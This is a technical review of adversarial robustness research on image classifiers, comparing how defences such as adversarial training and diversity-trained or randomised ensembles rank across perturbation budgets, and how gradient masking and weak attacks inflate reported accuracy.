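Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, kept the training method fixed and varied its budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, then tested each network at all four budgets. AutoAttack gave these accuracies for ResNet-18:

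| Training budget | Tested at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 83.7% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
| 2/255 | 82.9% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 74.3% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |

The order at 8/255 is the reverse of the order at 1/255, and all six pairs have changed places by 4/255. With a larger network, one pair changes later. The model trained at 4/255 leads the one trained at 8/255 by 63.1% to 60.9% when tested at 4/255, but trails it by 31.5% to 37.5% at 8/255. Neither paper tests perturbations above 8/255, so neither can show whether the leaders there would keep their places against larger ones.

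Hou and Liu also compare rival training methods, but only with 20 steps of PGD. NuAT, which adds a penalty to a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, trails PGD-AT by 2.7 points at 1/255 and leads by 3.1 at 8/255. PGD-AT stays ahead of TRADES at every budget, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Gaps of that size are hard to trust without a stronger attack. At 8/255, the paper's own network, which takes the expected budget as an extra input, led PGD-AT in accuracy by 45.2% to 43.1% under PGD but trailed it by 25.3% to 31.3% under AutoAttack.

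Differences in training can also change rankings. TRADES leads PGD-AT by nine points at 8/255 on RobustBench, but trails it by about three in Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet-18 experiments. Both comparisons use AutoAttack. A ranking of trained networks therefore reflects more than the training methods, and changing the network or the training settings can affect it as much as changing the perturbation budget.

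### Papers that report a stable leader

Some recent papers report the same winner at several budgets, including budgets above 8/255. *TAROT* (2025) studies models that must work on a new kind of image, such as photographs instead of product pictures. Its method beat the alternatives at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 on two image collections of everyday objects. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) trains models on very small synthetic datasets, and its method kept its advantage at both 4/255 and 8/255 in most settings. In both papers, the method that stays first is the one the paper introduces, so there is some risk of selection bias. The other methods may also change order even when the winner stays the same.

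Other papers train a new network for each budget, so they compare training recipes rather than finished defences. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the new recipe led under AutoAttack at both 4/255 and 12/255. At 4/255 its accuracy was 62.1%, just ahead of the 61.6% for FGSM training, a fast method that uses a single attack step. At 12/255 the new recipe had 32.1%, while N-FGSM, a variant with added noise, had 30.2% and FGSM training collapsed to 0.0%.

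*SORA* (2026) reports three fast recipes within half a point of each other at 4/255 under a ten-step PGD attack: SORA at 66.9%, MultiGrad at 66.5% and N-FGSM at 66.4%. N-FGSM was ahead of SORA by 0.1 points at 8/255 and 0.2 points at 12/255, less than the variation between runs. MultiGrad was still within a point of the leader at 12/255 but fell to zero at 16/255, where N-FGSM scored 29.2% and SORA 27.1%. MultiGrad's collapse would have been hard to predict from its results at the smaller budgets.

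## How do ensemble defences fare as the perturbation grows?

Ensemble defences usually average the probabilities that their member networks give each class. An attacker then needs one perturbation that defeats the combination, which should be harder to find if the networks have different weaknesses. Four well-known methods from 2019 to 2021 (ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS) train the members to differ. On CIFAR-10, all four lose most of their accuracy before the perturbation reaches the reference budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Such ensembles keep far more of their accuracy when adversarial training is added.

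### What different weaknesses can buy

Suppose two linear models each change their answer when the image moves a distance of 1 in that model's most sensitive direction. If the two directions are the same, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1 fools both models. If they are at right angles, the attacker has to move the image by 1 in each direction, and the shortest perturbation that does this is the diagonal, with a length of √2. For N models with perpendicular directions the length is √N, so fooling eight models would take a perturbation about 2.8 times as long as fooling one.

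This factor multiplies the members' margins, which are tiny in ordinary networks. Dong and colleagues measured a median ℓ∞ margin of 0.002 for their undefended CIFAR-10 network under the basic iterative method (BIM). That margin would have to grow more than 15-fold to reach 8/255. Real networks have curved decision boundaries, so they can depart from the linear analysis, but diversity alone looks unlikely to protect ordinary networks at the reference budget.

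Under ℓ∞, the benefit of perpendicular sensitive directions depends on which parts of the image the models use, and it can disappear altogether. If one linear model uses only the left half of the image and the other only the right half, their sensitive directions are perpendicular, but fooling both takes no larger a perturbation than fooling one, because an ℓ∞ attacker may change every colour value at once. The directions are also perpendicular if both models give every value weights of equal size but agree on the signs of only half the weights. In that case, fooling both takes a perturbation twice as large as fooling one.

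Some ensembles take a majority vote instead of an average. With three voters, the vote is right as long as two of them are, so the ensemble's margin on an image is at least the second-smallest of the members' margins. If each member is robust on a share p of the images and the members fail independently, at least two are robust on a share 3p² − 2p³. This guarantees 78.4% robust accuracy for p = 70%, but only 21.6% for p = 30%. A large enough allowed perturbation pushes every member below 50%, and the guarantee is then lower than the robust accuracy of a single member. The vote can still do better than its guarantee if no single perturbation fools two members.

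Averaging the members' probabilities can produce the wrong class even when most members are correct. If two members give the correct class 51% and the third gives a wrong class 99%, the wrong class can have the highest average.

### Four ways to make the members differ

ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2019, works on the members' outputs. Its training loss is

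$$\sum_i \ell\big(F_i(x),y\big)\;-\;\lambda_1 H\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_i F_i(x)\Big)\;-\;\lambda_2\log V^2$$

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, F_i(x) holds member i's class probabilities, and H is the entropy of their average, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. V is the volume that the members' probabilities for the wrong classes span. It is large when the members disagree about the runner-up: on a photograph of a frog, one might give its spare probability to "deer" and another to "cat". Nothing in this loss directly controls which changes to the image would move those probabilities.

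GAL (gradient alignment loss), by Kariyappa and Qureshi, also from 2019, works on the gradients, which list how each member's loss responds to each colour value. It adds this term to the classification loss:

$$\log\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla\ell_i,\nabla\ell_j)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Minimising it makes a step that raises one member's loss less likely to raise another's. But *TRS* (2021) points out that the cosine for a pair is lowest when their gradients are exactly opposite, which makes the two models contradict each other. A gradient also describes the loss only very close to the image, so two members with perpendicular gradients there may still share a weakness a little further away.

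The method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, looks for the patterns that mislead each member and trains the other members to ignore them. Take a photograph x of a cat and a photograph x_s of a ship, with label y_s. First, an optimiser changes the ship within a small ℓ∞ budget until a hidden layer h_j of member j responds as it does to the cat:

$$x'_j=\arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|h_j(z)-h_j(x)\|_2^2$$

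A person still sees a ship, but member j tends to answer "cat". Every other member i then learns to call the altered picture a ship:

$$\min_{F_i}\ \sum_{j\ne i}\ell\big(F_i(x'_j),\,y_s\big)$$

The members take turns training, and the method picks a layer at random for each pass through the data. Each member trains on images that fool the others but never on images that fool itself. So it can keep its own fragile features, which help clean accuracy, as long as the other members rely on different ones.

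DVERGE nearly eliminated transfer between members. With three members and a budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% in an ADP ensemble. In a GAL ensemble, over 80% transferred between two of the three members. Yet PGD against the whole DVERGE ensemble at the same budget reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. An attacker with access to all three members can follow the gradient of their average to search for a perturbation that fools the ensemble, even when few adversarial examples transfer between members.

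TRS (transferability reduced smooth ensemble) combines dissimilar gradients with small ones. For each pair of members F and G it adds

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla\ell_F,\nabla\ell_G)\big|\;+\;\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\Big(\|\nabla\ell_F(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla\ell_G(\hat x)\|_2\Big)$$

to the members' average classification loss. The absolute value makes perpendicular gradients the best outcome instead of opposite ones. The second term searches a small region around the image for the point where the two losses are steepest and then flattens them there, and r grows during training. The search is expensive. On the same graphics card, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 1,292 seconds with TRS, 350 with DVERGE, 139 with GAL and 33 with ADP.

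Most of TRS's benefit comes from its flattening term. *TRS* reports that on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 0.02, the full method scores 15.1%, the flattening term alone 13.8% and the similarity term alone 0.0%. A single network could also use a flattening penalty, so a large part of the gain may not depend on having an ensemble.

### How far the TRS bound reaches

*TRS* also proves a limit on how often one perturbation can fool two models. Let both models be right on the clean image, and let the attacker try to make both answer the same wrong class, the target, with a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε. The probability of success is at most

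$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean images, and ℓmin is the smallest loss that either model gives the target class on any input. B is the largest gradient size, S is the largest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, and β limits how quickly a gradient can change as the image changes.

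The terms in the denominator follow the attacker's options:

1. To succeed, the attacker must make the loss on the true label larger than the loss on the target, in both models.
2. The attacker can lower the loss on the target by about εB.
3. No direction lies close to both gradients unless the gradients are similar. In at least one model, the attacker can therefore raise the loss on the true label by only about εB√((1+S)/2).
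4. Curvature can add up to βε² to these changes.

If all of this is too little to close the gap ℓmin, that model's loss on the true label must already have been high on the clean image. Such images are rare when the average loss is low, because by Markov's inequality the share of images with a loss of at least D is at most ξ/D. Adding the shares for the two models gives the bound. The argument uses only the length of the perturbation, so it covers an attacker who optimises against both models at once.

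The bound holds only while the denominator is positive. With the invented values ℓmin = 1, B = 10 and β = 20, the denominator for perpendicular gradients (S = 0) is 1 − 17.07ε − 20ε², which reaches zero at about ε = 0.055. For identical gradients (S = 1), the denominator reaches zero at about ε = 0.048. The bound becomes useless a little earlier, when it reaches 100%. If both average losses are 0.1, this happens at ε = 0.045 for perpendicular gradients and ε = 0.039 for identical ones.

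The same numbers show that the gradient directions have little effect on the bound. At ε = 0.02, the bound is 34% for identical gradients and 31% for perpendicular ones. Making the gradients perpendicular extends the bound's reach from 0.048 to 0.055, but keeping them identical and halving B extends it to 0.085. This fits the experiment in which flattening produced most of the improvement.

These values of ε are ℓ2 lengths, so they aren't directly comparable with the ℓ∞ budgets in the experiments. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows an ℓ2 length of 0.55. The constants are also worst cases over all inputs, so a single image on which one model assigns substantial probability to the target class can make ℓmin small and shrink the range of ε the bound covers to almost zero. The bound also limits how often both models fail together, but an averaging ensemble can fail because one model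 does.

### Results below 8/255

*TRS* compares the four methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-20, a small network, for every member. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs. PGD here takes 50 steps:

| Ensemble | FGSM at 0.02 | PGD at 0.01 | PGD at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
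| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

TRS leads DVERGE at both PGD budgets, 0.01 and 0.02 (about 2.6/255 and 5.1/255). The lead shrinks from 13 points to under five because neither ensemble has much accuracy left at 0.02. The order is very different under FGSM, where ADP leads TRS by nearly 15 points at a budget that reduces ADP's accuracy to 0.1% under PGD. Fifty PGD steps are too few to test ADP reliably. Increasing the steps to 1,000 at 0.01 lowers its accuracy from 9.0% to 2.9%, which puts it behind GAL, which drops only to 7.8%. TRS and DVERGE lose 0.3 and 1.4 points.

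DVERGE and TRS do swap ranks when the attacker can't see the ensemble and has to craft perturbations on other networks. DVERGE is ahead on clean images (91.9% to 86.7%) and still narrowly ahead at a perturbation size of 0.01 (83.3% to 82.3%). TRS leads at 0.02 (76.1% to 69.0%) and at 0.07 (26.7% to 0.8%). This looks like the familiar reversal in which a model with higher clean accuracy falls behind one that loses accuracy more slowly.

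Another apparent reversal, between the ensemble defences GAL and ADP, is an artefact of the attack. Yang and colleagues attacked ensembles of different sizes with PGD at seven budgets, using 1,000 test images and averaging over three training runs. With eight members, GAL led ADP by 38.8% to 12.7% at 0.01 and by 9.4% to 4.9% at 0.02, but trailed it by 0.9% to 2.5% at 0.03. They also tested both ensembles with perturbations crafted on ordinary networks, and ADP scored 0.4% at 0.02 and 0% at 0.03. An attacker with full access could use those perturbations too, so ADP's real accuracy is no higher than these scores, and it has no real lead over GAL at 0.03. Yang and colleagues suspect that ADP causes obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking.

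Dong and colleagues tested ADP at 8/255. Under FGSM, a one-step attack, ADP and PGD-AT both scored 56.0%. Under the iterative BIM, ADP fell to 12.2% but PGD-AT only to 48.3%. NATTACK uses no gradients and instead learns where around an image to sample for adversarial examples. It left ADP with 2.4% and PGD-AT with 48.6%, a gap of 46.2 points that a comparison using only FGSM would have missed.

Attacks stall on ensembles often enough that researchers have built special attacks for them, such as MORA. Even so, researchers still publish new ensemble defences with only the older tests. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several student networks to imitate one teacher. When a student learns from the teacher's scores for a picture, the method divides each wrong class's score by a different number. It reshuffles these numbers for each student, so the students learn different relations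 between the wrong classes. The true class always gets the smallest divisor, which keeps its signal sharp. As in ADP, the diversity lies in the probabilities of the wrong classes.

Naseem and colleagues report that E-SMAD lowers attack success rates under FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and that its results are competitive with those of ADP and GAL. All four attacks need gradients, and AutoAttack is not among them. Given how ADP fared under stronger attacks, these results don't yet establish how E-SMAD ranks at 8/255.

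### Adding adversarial training

Yang and colleagues concede that DVERGE spreads vulnerabilities among the members without removing them, so a larger perturbation still finds them. They therefore combined it with adversarial training:

$$\min_{F_i}\ \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\ell\big(F_i(x'_j),y_s\big)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(F_i(x_s+\delta),y_s\big)$$

The second term trains each member on adversarial examples made for itself, with a budget of 8/255. The comparison ensemble used adversarial training alone. With five members each, the two ensembles had these accuracies:

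| Budget | Full access: adversarial training only | Full access: with DVERGE | Transfer attack: adversarial training only | Transfer attack: with DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6% | 83.4% | 78.6% | 83.4% |
| 0.01 | 69.6% | 73.2% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.02 | 59.5% | 59.2% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| 0.03 | 48.5% | 42.2% | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| 0.05 | 26.2% | 17.2% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| 0.07 | 9.2% | 3.6% | 63.3% | 61.7% |

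Against an attacker with full access, the curves cross just below 0.02, or about 5/255. DVERGE helps at small perturbations but lowers robustness by six points near the reference budget. Against the transfer attacker, the combined ensemble stays ahead until somewhere between 0.06 and 0.07, roughly twice the reference budget. The crossing point therefore depends on what the attacker knows as well as on the two defences.

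Yang and colleagues attribute the loss at large budgets to limited capacity, because a small network that learns many fragile features has less room for robust ones. Their other results support this explanation. Adding members increases the weight of the DVERGE term, because each member then has more partners to differ from. Going from three members to eight raised the combined ensemble's clean accuracy from 81.4% to 85.0% but lowered its accuracy at 0.03, near the reference budget, from 44.1% to 40.8%.

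TRS also adds less to adversarial training as the perturbation grows, at least on CIFAR-10. *TRS* scores ensembles only on images they label correctly before the attack. Under PGD, adding TRS to an adversarially trained ensemble raised the score from 88.4% to 90.7% at 0.01, but only from 76.1% to 76.6% at 0.02. According to the paper's summary, the benefit grows at large budgets, which fits its transfer tests on MNIST better. In those tests, the ensemble with adversarial training alone fell from 91.6% at 0.35 to 8.1% at 0.40, while the version with TRS stayed at 98.5%. The paper tested PGD with full access only up to 0.15 on MNIST, so a direct attack might have ended that lead at a much smaller perturbation.

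### Ensembles at the reference budget

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, offer a theoretical reason to expect ensembles to help. Adversarial training flattens a network's loss, which makes it harder to separate two similar images from different classes. Deng and Mu prove that two networks, combined by averaging or by taking the higher probability, make fewer errors on such pairs than one network does on average. The proof requires, among other conditions, that each network classify one image in the pair correctly, with enough confidence, at least 42.5% of the time. It covers only two simple fully connected networks, and it compares them with one network of the same kind, not with one twice the size. The theorem also doesn't include a perturbation budget, so it doesn't show how the advantage changes as the attack gets stronger.

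Their practical method, iGAT, fine-tunes an existing ensemble. It attacks the whole ensemble, distributes the resulting adversarial examples among the members, and penalises the most confident prediction of any member when the ensemble is wrong. Each example usually goes to a member that already gives the correct class a high probability. With eight members, the best one has a 50% chance of receiving it, the second 25% and the last 0.4%. With ADP as the base, iGAT scored 46.3% under PGD, compared with 42.6% for random distribution and 41.3% for favouring the weakest members.

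Under AutoAttack at 8/255, iGAT raised ADP's accuracy from 35.5% to 40.4%, but DVERGE's only from 39.2% to 39.5%. How an ensemble combined its members' predictions mattered more than iGAT did. Deng and Mu's GAL ensemble scored 36.8% when it averaged the probabilities, and 9.3% when it took the highest probability that any member gave each class. Taking the maximum helps an attacker because it lets one overconfident member decide the answer.

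In a newer method, CEAT, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, each member concentrates on images that divide the others. CEAT penalises changes in member a's output between the clean and the attacked image, and multiplies the penalty by

$$e^{\mu|h_b-h_c|}$$

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that members b and c give the correct class. With μ = 5, the factor is 1 if b and c agree and about 55 if one gives 90% and the other 10%. Member a has the deciding vote on such images, so its training should matter most there.

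Both papers report AutoAttack results at the CIFAR-10 reference budget, and they disagree about the older methods:

| Method | Deng and Mu, eight members | Li and colleagues, three members |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 44.3% |
| TRS | 9.1% | 39.1% |
| Best new method | 40.4% (iGAT with ADP) | 51.8% (CEAT) |

ADP and GAL score close to zero at this budget without adversarial training, so these versions almost certainly include it. TRS was probably combined with adversarial training in one study but not the other, which would explain the 30-point difference. A ranking of ensemble methods can therefore depend more on whether the evaluator added adversarial training than on the methods themselves.

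CEAT's lead also owes less to its new loss than the table suggests. Li and colleagues tested their ensemble without the added loss terms, training each member on adversarial examples made for the whole ensemble. This version scored 56.4% under 20-step PGD, five points above the best earlier method, FASTEN, at 51.4%. The full CEAT loss added only another three points.

### Does an ensemble beat one larger network?

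An ensemble of eight networks needs about eight times as much computation per prediction as one of its members. A fair comparison would be with a single network that uses as much computation as the whole ensemble, but none of these studies includes one. iGAT and CEAT were tested only at perturbations of about 8/255, so their ranking at larger perturbations is unknown.

The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who varied the number of members in their plain adversarially trained ensembles. Going from three members to eight more than doubled the computation but raised accuracy only from 48.2% to 48.9% at the reference budget of 0.03, from 26.1% to 26.6% at 0.05 and from 9.5% to 9.6% at 0.07. They didn't measure the step from one member to three, which may improve accuracy more.

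Scores from other papers can't show how much CEAT gains from combining networks. CEAT's 51.8% is well above PGD-AT's 44.04% on RobustBench and just below the 53.08% of TRADES, which uses a single but far larger network. The current RobustBench leader, also a single network, scores 73.71%. CEAT is also far above the 31.3% that Hou and Liu obtained at 8/255 by adversarially training one ResNet-18, which despite its name is many times larger than three ResNet-20s together. Averaging alone is unlikely to put three small networks 20 points ahead of a much larger one, so differences in training probably account for much of that gap.

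## Can a high score at a large perturbation mean that the attack failed?

Yes, and evaluators often mistake a failed attack for robustness. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences by early 2025. Gradient masking is a frequent cause of the mistake. Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the loss, and a model masks its gradients when they don't point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The attack then misses those examples, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

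Suppose a defence rounds every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to an ordinary network. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to find an attack. Measured accuracy stays close to clean accuracy at 8/255, 16/255 and beyond. Yet a change of about 8/255 can move any value to a neighbouring multiple, which changes the network's input by 16/255, so the network may be no more robust with the defence than without it.

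Masking distorts rankings most at large budgets. At a small budget, a model's real accuracy is still close to its clean accuracy, so even a useless attack can't overstate it by much. At a large budget, real accuracy may be near zero while the accuracy measured with a useless attack stays near clean accuracy. Suppose an honestly evaluated defence scores 55% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, while a masked one scores 75% and 70% but has real accuracies of 10% and 0%. The masked defence appears to lead by 20 points at 8/255 and by 50 at 16/255. A lead that grows with the budget could therefore come from a strong defence or from a failed attack.

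### Checks for a failed attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the symptoms of masking, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) provides a longer checklist. Three of their checks need only attacks that an evaluator already has.

True robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows, so measured accuracy should not either. If it does, the attack has missed perturbations that it found at a smaller budget. But the rounding defence passes this check because its curve is flat, and any masked model whose curve falls slowly passes too.

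With a budget of half the colour range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image one label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, where each class has a tenth of the test images. With the full range, the attacker can replace an image with any other, so a successful attack must reduce robust accuracy to 0%. A score above these limits proves that the attack failed, but success at these budgets doesn't show that the attack also works at 8/255.

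An iterative attack must do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, since it could take the single step first and continue from there. The ADP ensemble passed this check in Dong and colleagues' tests at 8/255, where iterative BIM reduced its accuracy far more than one-step FGSM did. Its accuracy under BIM was still about five times its accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients.

An evaluation that fails any of these checks is wrong, but one that passes them all may still be wrong, because none of the checks compares the attack's result with the true margin, which nobody knows.

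### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence in 2024, and it looked good under unlimited perturbations. An unbounded attack that started from a blank image produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) still found severe gradient masking.

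The defence is an ensemble inside a single network. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise and reads a prediction from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions:

1. It shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's top class has a score of 0.
2. It shifts each class's scores so that the highest among the layers is 0.
3. It gives each class its third-highest score.

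This stops one overconfident layer from determining the answer. It also means that only a few of the layers' scores affect the result at a time, and a small change to the image can alter which ones.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Averaging over the random noise smoothed the surface on a large scale but left small spikes. This may be why the unbounded attack worked, since a large movement can pass over spikes that stop a small one.

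They also used a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that avoids the problem of the unknown margin. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack on the altered model. A sound attack should always succeed, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

Their stronger attacks then lowered the defence's accuracy at 8/255 step by step:

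| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

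The defence's 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack would rank it above TRADES (53.08%) and PGD-AT (44.04%) on CIFAR-10. A better attack with the same perturbation budget lowered its accuracy to 10.9%, far below both. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, but a fall of 51 points is much larger than the sampling error.

A faulty attack can also make a defence look too weak. The first version of this re-evaluation ran the attack in successive stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. As a result, the final perturbations were up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. Fort found the bug. The corrected attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program evaluates them.

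### Randomised ensembles

A randomised ensemble picks one of its members at random for each prediction. The attacker knows the members and the probability of picking each one, but not which one the ensemble will pick. Robust accuracy here means the average accuracy over that random choice, under the perturbation that lowers this average most.

The usual attack on a randomised ensemble is adaptive PGD, which follows the gradient of the members' average loss. Papers often call it APGD, but it isn't the APGD in AutoAttack. It can fail against two linear members whose most sensitive directions are perpendicular, each with an ℓ2 margin of 1. Suppose the ensemble picks each member half the time and the budget is 1.2. Moving the image straight towards one member's boundary fools that member and cuts accuracy to 50%. Adaptive PGD instead follows the average gradient along the diagonal, which moves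 the image by only 0.85 in each direction and fools neither member. Accuracy under adaptive PGD therefore stays at 100% up to a budget of 1.41, although the true figure drops to 50% at a budget of 1.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove that when an ensemble's members are linear, adaptive PGD takes the same steps as ordinary PGD on a linear classifier that may not belong to the ensemble. Their attack, ARC, works through the members one at a time and keeps a change only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't rise. If all the members are linear and label the image correctly, ARC provably finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists.

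They tested it on pairs of networks trained with boosted adversarial training (BAT), a method by Pinot and colleagues. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second learns from adversarial examples made for the first. These are the accuracies of the pairs, and of the first network on its own:

| Dataset and budget | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Random pair, adaptive PGD | Random pair, ARC |
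|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 62.4% | 61.1% | 69.2% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the pair went from 15 points ahead of the single network to about two behind. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the perturbation budget, ARC remained much stronger than adaptive PGD. Ten random restarts made adaptive PGD weaker, raising the measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%, because the perturbation with the highest average loss isn't always the one that fools the most members.

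The 61.1% cannot be the ensemble's true accuracy under attack. Ordinary PGD fools the first network on 54.3% of images, and the ensemble picks that network about 90% of the time. An attacker who ignores the second network therefore causes an error at least 49% of the time, so accuracy is at most 51%.

A similar calculation shows that ARC missed some successful attacks on SVHN, where the pair appears to beat the single network by 52.0% to 49.0%. The attacker can fool the second network on every image and the first on 51% of them. Whatever the odds of picking each network, the attacker can cause an error at least half the time by targeting the right one, so the pair's true accuracy is at most 50%.

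### What randomisation can gain

Two members can gain from randomisation only on images where the attacker can fool either of them but can't fool both with one perturbation. Let r be the share of such images, and let η₁ and η₂ be the members' error rates under attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that mixing beats the better member exactly when

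$$r > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

and that the best mix is then half and half, with an error of

$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-r)$$

If both members have an error of 50% and r is 20%, mixing lowers the error to 40%. If the second member's error is 75%, the difference between their errors exceeds r and the defender should use the first member alone. The best choice is always an even split or a single member, though other splits can tie with it. Researchers using adaptive PGD found a unique best split of 90 to 10 for BAT, which was another sign that the attack had failed.

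For more members, with errors sorted from smallest to largest, the ensemble's error is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. Five networks with an error of 58% each could in principle reach an error of 11.6%, or an accuracy of 88.4%, but only if no perturbation fooled two of them at once, which is far from what happens in practice. Under ARC at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Dbouk and Shanbhag measured an accuracy of 42.0% for one small adversarially trained network and 45.8% for a random choice among five trained independently. BARRE, their method for training members to complement each other, reached 47.4%. On two larger architectures, it gained 3.7 and 3.4 points over a single network.

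The gain requires no extra computation per prediction, since only one member runs. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found that a larger single network, trained adversarially, can match the robustness and computation of an averaging ensemble trained by a method called MRBoost.

The formula for two members also suggests that randomisation helps less at very large budgets. As the budget grows, a single perturbation can fool both members on more images, so r eventually shrinks towards zero and the advantage disappears.

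### Ensembles trained for diversity

DVERGE, ADP and TRS train the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses, so their average gradient is a poor guide for an attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag combined three DVERGE networks into a randomised ensemble that chose each network with equal probability. Each network was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made for another member, but failed completely on those made for itself. At a perturbation of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under adaptive PGD, nearly as high as the single adversarially trained network's, but 14.9% under ARC. ARC also reduced accuracy more than adaptive PGD did on ensembles of ADP and TRS networks, by a large margin for TRS.

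These methods normally average their members' outputs instead of picking one member. In 2022 Yu, Gao and Xu introduced MORA, an attack on such ensembles that changes how much weight each member's gradient gets. Gradients added with equal weight can cancel, and the attacker often doesn't need to fool every member to change the average. Under MORA, most of the ensembles they tested had an accuracy at or near 0% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02. TRS leads DVERGE by less than five points at that budget when the attack is 50 steps of PGD, and that lead could easily vanish under an attack as strong as MORA.

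### Two recent results at large budgets

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) reports 63% accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation of 16/255, four times the reference budget. The defence puts four small filters in front of an existing classifier and applies one at random to each image. Training makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so a perturbation made for one filter often fails on another.

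The 63% comes from an attacker who knows the classifier but not that the filters exist. Guesmi and Shafique call such figures an upper bound. They also ran an attack that knows about the filters and averages gradients over several random draws, and its results on the same classifier (clean accuracy 80.5%) are much lower:

| Budget | Attacker unaware of the filters | Aware, 5 draws per step | Aware, 20 draws per step |
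|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 18.5% |
| 16/255 | 63.0% | not tested | not tested |

Robust accuracy can't rise as the allowed perturbation grows, so DRIFT's accuracy at 16/255 is at most about 18.5%, and the reported figure is at least 44 percentage points too high. Accuracy under the unaware attack falls smoothly throughout, so it passes the check for rising accuracy.

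The true accuracy may be even lower than 18.5%. Going from 10 draws to 20 still lowered accuracy by six points at 8/255, and Zhang and colleagues needed about 100 draws before their results settled. DRIFT's main comparison with rival defences, at 4/255, uses only five. With only four filters, an attacker could average over all of them instead of drawing at random. Attacks that follow an average gradient also work poorly when the filters' gradients differ, which is what DRIFT's training aims for. An attack like ARC might therefore lower the score further, but Guesmi and Shafique didn't try one.

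They did test for masking directly. The gradients neither vanished nor exploded, they matched the measured change in the loss over small changes to the image, and the loss surface looked smooth. These results show that the gradients are accurate close to the image, but not that following an average of them leads to the nearest adversarial example.

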